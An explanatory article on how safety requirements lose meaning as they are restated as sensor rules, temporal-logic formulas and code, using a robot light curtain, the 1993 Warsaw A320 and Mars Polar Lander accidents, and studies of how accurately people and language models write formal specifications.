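# How safety requirements lose meaning as they are translated between levels of abstraction

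## What does it mean for a safety requirement to keep its meaning?

A safety requirement states what must or must not happen in the world, in the words of the people who care about it. For example, a train must not enter an occupied stretch of track, or a payment must not leave the account without a manager's approval. A machine cannot act on such a statement directly, so engineers restate it several times, first in terms of what sensors can detect, then often in a formal logic, and finally as program code. Each restatement is at a different level of abstraction, which means it describes the system in its own vocabulary and leaves out different details. The requirement keeps its meaning if the final code permits the behaviour that the people who stated it meant to permit, and blocks the rest. Often the code does not quite do this, and the error can come from a step that seemed only to reword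 the requirement.

Take a robot arm in a factory cell, a fenced area with one open side for loading parts. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams between two posts, covers the opening, and the robot's controller gets a signal when something blocks a beam. The rule for this cell might go through four versions:

1. The arm must not move while a person is in the cell.
2. While the light curtain is interrupted, the arm is still.
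3. `always(beam_broken implies not moving)`
4. A loop that reads the curtain ten times a second and sets the arm's speed to zero if the beam is broken.

On a quick reading the four look equivalent. Every step between them loses something.

### Three steps down

Suppose a worker walks through the curtain and the arm stops. The worker takes one more step and stands beside the arm. The beams are now clear, so version 2 no longer applies and the arm may start with a person in the cell. The requirement was about a person being in the cell, but the curtain detects only someone crossing it. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, makes the same shift in wording when it recommends sensors that stop the robot "whenever a worker crosses the barrier", as a backup to interlocked gates.

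A distributor of safety equipment wrote to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, about a case of this kind. A 2,000-ton press had a bed so large that its four operators walked into it to load parts. A maintenance worker or passer-by could go through the light curtains into the bed unseen, and an operator looking the other way could then start a stroke. The distributor thought this unlikely, since the person would have to be "extraordinarily negligent", and asked whether the standard required the employer to deal with it. Although nothing was wrong with the curtains as devices, OSHA (1998) replied that they would not meet the intent of the standard under these circumstances.

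The second loss concerns time. Version 3 requires the arm to be still at every instant at which the beam is broken, including the first. Nobody who says version 2 means that, and no arm with mass can stop instantly. The press in the letter took 0.912 seconds to stop. Safety engineers deal with the delay by moving the curtain back. A leaflet from the International Social Security Association (ISSA, 2010) gives the minimum distance as S = (K × T) + C, where K is the speed at which a body approaches, T is the total reaction time including the machine's overtravel, and C is an allowance for how far a body part gets in before the curtain reacts. At 1.6 metres per second, the lower of the leaflet's two approach speeds, the 0.912 seconds of stopping time alone requires about 1.46 metres. Version 3 makes no allowance for stopping time, so a run in which the arm brakes exactly as designed violates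 it. People who say version 2 assume some time for stopping, and adding that allowance to version 3 requires a number that depends on where the curtain stands.

The third loss is in the code, which might look like this:

```
every 100 ms:
    reading = curtain.read()
    if reading == "broken":
        set_speed(0)
```

In the formula, `beam_broken` is a predicate, a named condition that is either true or false at a given moment. The program has a third case, in which no reading arrives. If a cable works loose, the comparison with "broken" is false, the loop does nothing, and the arm keeps moving. The program therefore treats a missing reading as "clear", though probably nobody decided that it should. OSHA requires the opposite for presses. According to its *Presence Sensing Devices*, a failure in the system must leave the normal stopping action working and block the next stroke until someone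 corrects the fault. A smaller defect is that the loop doesn't check the beam between readings, so it can miss a very brief interruption, and a person moving at 1.6 metres per second can get up to 16 centimetres further before it reacts.

### Requirements, specifications and the facts that join them

In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explained why the first of these steps differs in kind from ordinary programming. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as concerning only the environment, the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects. A specification states precisely what the machine must do, using only what the machine can sense or control. It must pass three tests. Everything it mentions must be visible to the machine, everything it constrains must be under the machine's direct control,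 and it must not depend on the future. Version 1 fails the first test because the controller cannot detect whether a person is in the cell. Version 2 comes closer, though strictly the controller commands a motor, and whether the arm stays still also depends on the brakes. A constraint is the executable form, the code or rule that permits, blocks or changes an action.

What links specification to requirement is a set of domain assumptions, facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The condition is usually credited to Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which Zave describes as the mature form of the framework, but the 1995 paper already has it:

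E, S ⊢ R

The requirement R must follow logically from the domain assumptions E and the specification S together. The specification alone is never enough. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) applies this condition to software agents built on language models and illustrates it with a lift. Sending the control signal fulfils the specification, but the requirement is that the lift arrives safely at the right floor.

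Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where entries must never exceed payments. The computer can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry. Deriving a specification therefore depends on facts about the turnstile: each entry follows a push, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. The resulting specification keeps *pushes* from exceeding coins, and requires the machine to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds once the two counts are equal. This is slightly stricter than the requirement, which would allow a visitor to push first and insert the coin before the barrier has carried them through. Jackson and Zave call the strengthening inevitable, because after a push the computer can neither stop the entry nor make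 the visitor pay.

For the robot cell, E would have to include at least three claims: anyone in the cell interrupts the curtain for as long as they are inside, the curtain reports every interruption, and a zero-speed command stops the arm before the person who broke the beam enters the cell. Given these claims, version 1 follows. The worker standing past the curtain makes the first claim false, so the deduction is still valid but no longer guarantees anyone's safety. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes the same situation in machine-learning systems, where the requirement fails while the specification still appears correct.

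A death in a Nebraska meat-packing plant in June 1999 shows how ordinary such an assumption can be. A light sensor near the end of a conveyor told the control system when a box was ready for collection. A 23-year-old operator, who had stepped onto the conveyor to watch a repair, apparently broke the beam with his foot, and a robotic platform of about 300 pounds came down and crushed his skull. The state's investigation, Nebraska Department of Labor's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999), focused mainly on the failure to cut power to the whole system before maintenance, and also recommended a protective grate. Both measures would have helped make true the assumption built into the controller's logic, that only boxes break the beam. People often leave such assumptions unwritten. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind published guarantees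 for computer-controlled physical systems, found that only a small share of the assumptions stated for safety concern sensing and perception, while far more concern the mathematical model.

### Too weak, too strong, and both

We can describe "losing meaning" more exactly by comparing two sets of traces, where a trace is one run of the system recorded as a sequence of states or events. I is the set of traces that people meant to allow, and C is the set that the constraint allows. Any difference between I and C is a translation error. The constraint is too weak if it allows traces that people meant to forbid (those in C but not in I), and too strong if it forbids traces that they meant to allow (those in I but not in C). The turnstile's specification is deliberately slightly too strong.

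The light-curtain rule errs in both directions, as single moments are enough to show. When the arm is still, neither version 1 nor version 3 objects. That leaves four situations with the arm moving:

| Person in cell | Beam broken | Requirement (version 1) | Constraint (version 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | allows | allows | agree |
| yes | yes | forbids | forbids | agree |
| yes | no | forbids | allows | too weak |
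| no | yes | allows | forbids | too strong |

The third row is the worker who has passed the curtain, and the fourth is a pallet of parts sliding through the opening with nobody nearby. These errors involve different situations, so fixing one may not affect the other, or may make it worse. The usual fix for the pallet error is muting, which temporarily switches off the curtain. The Safety Mag's *Know the benefits and limitations of light curtains, mats, new technologies* describes muting as common practice when pallets enter or leave a palletizing machine. Muting removes the fourth row's error while it lasts but enlarges the third row's, because the curtain can't detect anyone who follows the pallet in. The distributor in the 1998 letter proposed a second curtain across the press bed, muted for most of the stroke. OSHA answered that muting after the upstroke had finished would violate the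 standard, because the press could then begin another downstroke.

A software specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. *SpecRL* (2026) discusses one for a routine that finds the largest number in a list. The specification is too weak because it accepts any sufficiently large number as the answer, and too strong because it excludes empty lists, which the routine handles correctly.

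Much of the literature calls these relations "sound" and "complete", but papers differ on which word refers to which relation. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a formula is sound if everything it admits is intended, so a sound formula cannot be too weak. In *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a specification is sound if it does not reject valid implementations, so a sound specification cannot be too strong. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid this ambiguity.

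### Saying when

Version 3 is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes its main operators for robots. *Always p* holds if p is true at every position of the trace from now on. *Eventually p* holds if p is true at some position, now or later. *p until q* holds if q is true at some position and p is true at every position before it.

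A small change in such a formula can greatly change its meaning. In one example from the same tutorial, a robot must avoid an epoxy floor, among other duties. The tutorial, an introduction written by specialists, prints this part of the formula as *not always epoxy*, which is true even if the robot spends all but one moment on the epoxy. The text calls for *always not epoxy*, which differs only in the order of two symbols.

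*Until* offers a repair for the worker past the curtain. Leave braking time aside and let the arm, once stopped, stay stopped until someone outside the cell presses a reset button:

`always(beam_broken implies (not moving until reset))`

This closes the gap, provided that whoever presses the button has looked inside. But it introduces a subtle error. As defined above, *p until q* is true only if q eventually happens. If somebody breaks the beam and the plant then closes for good before anyone presses reset, the trace violates the formula even though the arm never moved again. The English "until" doesn't require q to happen, so the formula is too strong.

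*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) explains where the extra demand comes from. The paper treats a property as a set of infinite traces. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Any trace that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation from that point can satisfy the property. A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens, and every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Not moving until reset* combines the safety property "the arm does not move before a reset", which is all the engineer wanted, with the liveness property "a reset eventually comes".

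A monitor on a running machine can detect the violation of a safety property when it happens, provided it can observe the relevant states. It can never detect that a liveness property has failed, because the required event might still happen. Liveness properties are still needed, because an arm that is bolted to the floor and never switched on satisfies version 1, and only a liveness property such as "every part is eventually loaded" rules it out. The technical term "safety" is also narrower than the everyday word. For example, "the arm eventually releases a trapped worker" is about safety in the everyday sense but is technically a liveness property.

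A deadline turns a liveness demand into a safety property, since a missed deadline shows at a definite time. Signal temporal logic, which Tumova and colleagues also cover, attaches time intervals to the operators, so that the braking tolerance missing from version 3 can be written down:

`always(beam_broken implies eventually[0, 0.5 s] not moving)`

This formula is still too weak, because an arm that halts for an instant every 0.4 seconds and otherwise keeps swinging satisfies it. The engineer meant that the arm stops and stays stopped, so the formula must require both.

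### When nobody has decided

All of this assumes that the set I exists. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* explicitly assumes that each informal specification stands for a definite set of intended behaviours, known only to the user, and that where the text is ambiguous, the set follows the reading the user has in mind. This assumption can fail, because users sometimes have no reading of an ambiguous text in mind.

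Programming a robot is an example. A trained worker often has to stand inside the safeguarded space while the arm moves, guiding it with a hand-held control. According to OSHA's technical manual, the robot runs in manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second and moves only while the worker holds a three-position switch in its middle position. Version 1, read literally, forbids this. Its author may have meant to forbid it, but more likely was thinking of normal production and didn't consider programming. In that case, the traces of a programming session are neither in I nor outside it, and a controller that permits them is not a mistranslation. But the controller must either move the arm or hold it still, so whoever writes the code decides whether to allow such sessions, possibly without noticing that there is a decision to make.

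Ordinary requests to programmers leave the same kind of gap. Lahiri, writing about how AI-written code can differ from what users mean, gives the example of "remove duplicates", which for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. A system called TiCoder shows users such test cases and lets them answer "Yes", "No" or "Undef", the last of which allows for a user who has no view. Safety rules contain vaguer phrases. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once someone has fixed the context, the operating mode and the assumptions about the environment. Intentions also shift. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that real specifications are incomplete and, like requirements, change over time.

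It is therefore more realistic to sort traces into those that people meant to allow, those they meant to forbid, and those they have not decided about. Only disagreement over the first two groups is a translation error. Disagreement over the third means that a choice has not been made, and it has to be settled by asking the people entitled to make that choice, not by translating more carefully. A vendor or a programmer can abuse this third category by declaring any awkward case undecided. The distributor of 1998 was unsure whether the employer was responsible for a stranger in the press bed. It asked the regulator, which answered that the standard's intent already covered the case.

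## What is lost when a rule about the world becomes a rule about sensor readings?

The light curtain in the robot cell stood in for something the controller could not detect, a person being inside. Almost every safety rule for a physical machine needs such a stand-in. The reason, given in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), is that a machine and its environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. In a lift, for example, a floor sensor switching on is an event in the shaft and also a change in the computer's memory. The position of the lift car belongs to the shaft alone. Customers mostly care about things like the car's position, and the machine can control them only because the world dependably connects them to its sensors and switches.

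In Jackson's lift example, the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The program therefore switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor. The program doesn't need to contain the 8-inch figure. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, the program still switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

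Jackson recommends writing down, for each basic term in a formal rule, how to tell whether it applies in the world. He gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of what can happen otherwise. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve, so it was right only as long as the valve responded to the magnet. An explicit recognition rule for "valve shut" would have made this mistake less likely.

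According to Jackson, a specification must in the end reduce to rules of two forms: "whenever this condition holds, cause that event within a certain time" and "whenever this condition holds, do not permit that event". An airliner in 1993 and a spacecraft in 1999 had one rule of each form between them, and both rules depended on whether the craft was on the ground.

### Warsaw, 1993

After landing, an Airbus A320 slows down with the help of ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards. Neither should operate in the air. doc.surf's *Thrust reversal*, an encyclopedia article, notes that inadvertent reversal in flight has caused fatal accidents. The A320's computers therefore kept both systems locked until the aircraft was on the ground, which they judged from the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. The Polish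 accident report, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the logic, which amounts to this:

```
spoilers may extend if
    both main shock absorbers are compressed
    or wheel speed is above 72 knots on both main gears

reversers may deploy if
    both main shock absorbers are compressed
```

Compressing one shock absorber takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.

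On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw while a storm front was crossing the airport. Other pilots had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind over a short distance, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed this, though Airbus's own manual allowed only 15. The wind had meanwhile swung round behind them, and at touchdown they had a tailwind of 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The pilot was also banking to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right main gear touched first. The flight recorders show what followed:

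| Seconds after first contact | Metres past runway threshold | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | End of runway, at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Collision with an embankment |

During those first nine seconds the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did nothing, and called on the captain beside him to help. To detect the runway, the two shock absorbers needed a combined load of 12,600 kilograms, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of it. The second way of detecting the runway, by wheel speed, didn't help either, because the wheels reached 72 knots only about four seconds after the left gear came down. The Commission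 thought the aircraft had probably been aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, from the beginning. The captain and one passenger died in the accident.

A rough calculation from the recorded figures suggests that the aircraft might just have stopped on the runway if it had braked promptly. At first contact it was moving at 170 knots with 2,030 metres of runway left, so stopping in that distance required an average deceleration of about 1.9 m/s². By the time the left gear registered contact, the aircraft was moving at 154 knots with 1,275 metres left, which required about 2.5 m/s². According to the Commission, it achieved an average of about 2.1 m/s², although the brakes might have gripped less well if applied at the higher speed.

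The failed domain assumption was that an aircraft on the runway either presses down hard on both main landing gear legs or spins the wheels on both. This is true in an ordinary landing, but the combination of speed, bank and water made it false here. The code appears to have met its specification, since the Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers operated once the left shock absorber compressed. The constraint was too strong because it prevented braking that everyone wanted.

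The Commission blamed mainly the crew's decisions, because their instruments displayed the tailwind and they could still have broken off the landing. It listed the design of the aircraft as a further influence. The crew had no way to override the lock, and the Commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An override would help the next crew in this position, but it would also make it possible again to reverse thrust in the air, which the lock was meant to prevent.

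This logic was hard to describe even in prose. According to one section of the accident report, the wheel brakes do not depend on the shock absorbers, but according to another, compression of the shock absorbers armed all three braking systems. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight crew manual's description into a formal notation, which helped expose ambiguities and gaps in the manual's description.

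### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

The opposite error probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander was supposed to use rocket engines for the last part of its descent and shut them down when it touched the surface. The engines had to shut down within 50 milliseconds of contact, or their thrust could tip the lander over, but shutting them down too early would make it fall. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, and the first leg to signal contact would trigger the shutdown.

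The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt typically made the sensors give a brief false signal. The official investigation, the JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, prints the requirements for the whole system next to the software requirements that engineers derived from them. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA.) In paraphrase:

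| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before atmospheric entry to keep the processor's load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40 metres) | No equivalent |
| Test each sensor with two consecutive readings before using its data, and ignore any that appears to have failed | On enabling touchdown detection, mark as bad any sensor that indicates touchdown on two consecutive readings |
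| Determine touchdown from two consecutive readings of one sensor | Determine touchdown from two consecutive readings of any good sensor |

The second row shows the missing protection. The software requirements did specify when touchdown detection is enabled, but they restricted only when the software could announce a landing, and left open whether earlier readings could count towards it. The system requirement was also incomplete, because it was meant to protect against failed sensors and possible transients (brief false signals) but mentioned neither. A programmer reading the derived document would not have learned that the sensors could indicate a landing at 1,500 metres.

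Stripped of some checks, the flight code did this:

```
every 10 ms, for each leg:
    last = current
    current = read_sensor()
    if last and current:
        touchdown = true
    if touchdown and sensor_good and enabled:
        shut_down_engines()
```

The software never reset `touchdown` to false. If the unfolding leg produced a spurious signal that lasted for two readings, the variable would become true and stay that way. About a minute later, the radar would detect the 40-metre altitude and the software would test the sensors. The spurious signal would have ended by then, so the sensor would pass the test. All three conditions for shutdown would hold, and the engines would stop. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres per second, would hit the ground at about 20. The engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line that resets the variable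 in each cycle.

Most of the leg-deployment tests produced false signals long enough to cause this. Average durations ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more is certain to cover two readings. The Board concluded that in each of two tests on the 2001 lander at Mars-like temperatures, the signal from at least one leg would have shut the engines down. Requiring more readings in a row would have rejected longer false signals but, unlike the altitude condition, would have delayed shutdown after a real landing. To outlast a signal of 33 milliseconds, the software would have needed five readings, and the fifth comes at least 40 milliseconds after contact, which uses up nearly all of the 50 available.

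The lander's domain assumption was that a leg signals touchdown only when it touches the ground. This was likely to be false on any normal descent, whereas the assumption at Warsaw failed under an unusual combination of conditions. People on the lander project had measurements of the false signal from a test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line, without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A full deployment test in June 1998 could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were connected wrongly because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the deployment. The fault was discovered only after the lander was lost, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway.

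The code satisfied the software requirements as worded but violated the higher-level system requirements. Because the unit tests checked the software requirements, they did not cover the requirement in the lost sentence.

The fault in the code is certain, but the lander sent no data during its descent, so this account of its loss remains an inference. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, reproduced by SpaceNews, calls the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but adds that no flight data corroborate it and that other causes remain possible.

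### Counting the errors

Two accidents cannot show how common such errors are, but Robyn Lutz made an early attempt to count them. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) covers errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

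Lutz sorted the errors into four categories. About half (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software performed a function wrongly. In operating faults, it failed to do something it should have done, often checking that incoming data were reasonable. Conditional faults were nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of them were safety-related. Interface faults were incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

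Lutz then traced each error back to its human cause. In the first three categories, the main cause was developers' failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind the requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. She recommended, among other things, informal communication across teams and explicit requirements for checking inputs, but four years later the lander's sensor engineer was absent from the code review.

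These figures are old and describe two spacecraft from one agency, but later work is consistent with them. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements after deployment. NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. Only 18% of the incidents fell within the software discipline.

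The 55 incidents were chosen because they were failures, so they leave out all the occasions on which the software worked. The Warsaw aircraft alone had completed 6,721 flight cycles, and its landing logic presumably judged nearly all of them correctly. Missing requirements are probably also over-represented among accidents, because testing tends to remove errors that violate a written requirement, while an error that comes from a missing requirement can pass every test, as it did on the lander. The mix of recorded causes also depends on how hard investigators looked. Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT who reviewed spacecraft accidents, found that several official reports implicated the software but did not examine how it was developed.

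This objection applies less to Lutz's sample, because the errors she studied came from testing before launch and most never had the chance to cause an accident. Missing requirements were prominent there too, so accident selection can't be the whole explanation. But these errors had survived until late in development, when earlier checks had presumably removed many of the simpler ones. Neither Lutz nor NASA counted the requirements that engineers had translated correctly, so their percentages are shares of the errors and don't measure how often a translation fails. Measuring that would require having people translate a fixed set of requirements and checking every result, which is much easier with sentences and formulas than with aircraft.

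## How accurately do people and language models turn sentences into formal rules?

Researchers can give many people, or several language models, the same sentence or formula and check every answer, a test that is impractical with aircraft. Such tests involve three skills: writing a formula from a sentence, reading the formula to judge whether it is right (often done by a different person), and binding its predicates, which means linking each named condition to the right sensor, data field or object in the running system. An engineer could write `always(beam_broken implies not moving)` correctly and still connect `beam_broken` to the light curtain of the neighbouring cell. Error rates differ so much between these skills that a single accuracy figure for "translation" means little.

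### Short formulas about coloured lights

At a research talk on robot planning, the speaker opened with a short introduction to temporal logic. It contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. Two listeners did, and began to study how often this happens. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The shares of wrong answers were:

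| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing was about twice as error-prone as reading in every group, and it is the skill that produces the rule in the first place.

The most common writing mistake was to leave out *always*. The same mistake appears in reading. One question asked for the meaning of this formula, in which *after p* holds if p is true in the next state:

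`Red implies after(after(after(Red)))`

Sixteen people, four of them researchers, read the formula as if it began with *always*, so that whenever Red is on, it must be on again three steps later. Without *always*, a formula applies only at the first state. The misreading would rule out a run in which the light is off, then on for one step, then off for good, because Red is on in the second state and off in the fifth. The actual formula allows that run, along with every other run that starts with the light off. Similarly, without its *always*, the robot cell's rule, `beam_broken implies not moving`, would protect a worker only at the instant the controller starts up.

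Another formula that people misread was:

`always(Red implies (after(not Red) and after(after(Red))))`

The formula requires each flash of the red light to be followed by a dark state and then another flash, so the light blinks forever once it comes on. But the formula doesn't require a first flash, and a panel that stays dark also satisfies it. Several people answered that the light blinks forever, which leaves out this case.

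The researchers had trouble of their own with *eventually*. Four of their answers assumed that *eventually* picks out the first state in which Red is on, as in this attempt to express that the light comes on for a single state, at any point in the run:

`eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`

The formula is too weak because *eventually* can refer to any state. If the light flashes five times and then goes dark, the fifth flash satisfies the formula. A correct version is `(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))`, which keeps the light off before and after its only flash. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. About half of the 2021 students thought that *p until q* can hold even if q never happens, which is the mistake in the reset rule for the robot arm.

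Some of the wrong answers came from ambiguous English rather than a misunderstanding of logic. In 2021, 18 of the students' wrong formulas, about one in seven, were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. "Blue will turn on", for example, can mean that Blue is on at some point, or that it is off and then comes on. The participants also had no tool to show them example runs of their formulas, which might have helped. On the other hand, these formulas were much shorter than most real specifications.

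### Reading a rule to approve it

A safety reviewer has to decide whether everything a formula allows is acceptable, which is harder than paraphrasing the formula. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a rule in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic with time intervals. The blue team would follow some plan that satisfied the rule. To win, it had to avoid the stationary red players and bring the flag home.

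Participants chose from three answers: every plan that satisfies the rule wins, no plan can satisfy the rule, or some plan that satisfies it loses. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the rules in the pool were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50%.

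Many participants tended to judge rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A winning plan is not evidence that a rule is strong enough, because rules that are too weak also allow winning plans. To check a rule's strength, a reviewer has to search for a losing plan that the rule allows.

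Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were highly confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The other participants were only slightly more confident when they were right.

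The participants were new to this task, and few had more than a few dollars at stake, so professional reviewers might do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman's data, in which people judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants were worse at recognising a violation than a match. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which describes a follow-up experiment, reports in its title that the difficulty remains "even when showing your work".

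Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can easily interpret temporal logic, but none had tested this on anyone other than their own authors.

### Well formed and wrong

Language models now write many of these formulas, and the models are easy to overrate because the easiest checks test only form. A parser can confirm that a formula is grammatical, and a solver can confirm that it can be satisfied, but neither compares it with the original sentence. If a user asks for block A on block B and the model writes the goal as B on A, the parser accepts it, a planning program finds a plan, and the robot stacks the blocks in the wrong order.

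*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately language models translate descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for a starting state and a goal. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Because many different PDDL texts can describe the same problem, a program compares the meaning of the model's PDDL with that of a reference answer. It turns each into a graph of objects and facts, adds facts that the goal implies but leaves unstated, and checks whether the two graphs match one to one.

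Of the descriptions that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that the researchers had trained further on this task, did best, with 34.2%. Some of the errors had little to do with meaning. The models kept adding object types, such as "ball" or "room", which are common in published PDDL but which two of the three notations in the test did not have. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these types.

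The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that "only 24.8 % to 34.2 %" of translations into PDDL are semantically correct on one benchmark, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. The two figures are the scores of two models from 2024, one of them specially trained, rather than a range for language models in general. Later models do much better on a related and arguably harder task.

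### Specifications for competition problems

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications instead of programs for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The specifications were for Verus, a tool that proves that Rust programs meet their specifications. Each specification has one condition that valid inputs satisfy and another that correct outputs satisfy. The models worked as agents, with up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could run Verus on three sample cases.

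Agarwal and colleagues then ran each specification on an average of more than 200 hidden test cases per problem. Many came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs, so the tests included wrong outputs that real programs had produced. A specification passed only if it correctly accepted or rejected every test case.

| Model | Passed all tests | Accepted everything it should |
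|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The three lowest-ranked models often failed because their specifications did not compile. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the table shows performance in early 2026 rather than an upper limit on what models can do.

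Comparing the two columns shows whether the faulty specifications were too weak or too strong. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 245 problems, and on 54 of them its specification did not compile. Based on the published percentages, about 109 more specifications were too weak, meaning they accepted everything they should but also something wrong. The remaining 82 or so were too strong because they rejected something valid, and some of these may also have been too weak. Tests with only valid examples would have missed the roughly 109 specifications that were only too weak.

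One of the weak specifications was for a problem that asks for all the whole numbers in some range to be sorted into pairs, such that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required the numbers to be in range, to be different and to appear once each, and it expressed the condition on divisors like this:

`a % 2 != 0 or b % 2 != 0`

The specification requires only that at least one of the two numbers be odd. Every pair without a common divisor greater than 1 meets this condition, because two even numbers share the divisor 2. But many pairs that do have a common divisor also meet it. For the range 3 to 6, a competitor's program had produced the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The specification accepted (3, 6) because 3 is odd, even though both numbers are divisible by 3. If someone had used this specification to verify that program, Verus could have certified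 a wrong answer as correct.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that was too strong for a problem about circles centred on a horizontal line. The task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie inside or on at least one circle. Gemini's specification contained what was in effect a second program to compute the count. It cut the circles into horizontal strips, sorted the strips, merged those that overlapped and added up their lengths. This program had a bug. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1, the right count is 13, because the small circle adds no new points, but the specification rejected 13. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same problem with a simpler method, in which the circle that reaches highest in each vertical column determines how many points to count there. In this example, the columns contain 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 points.

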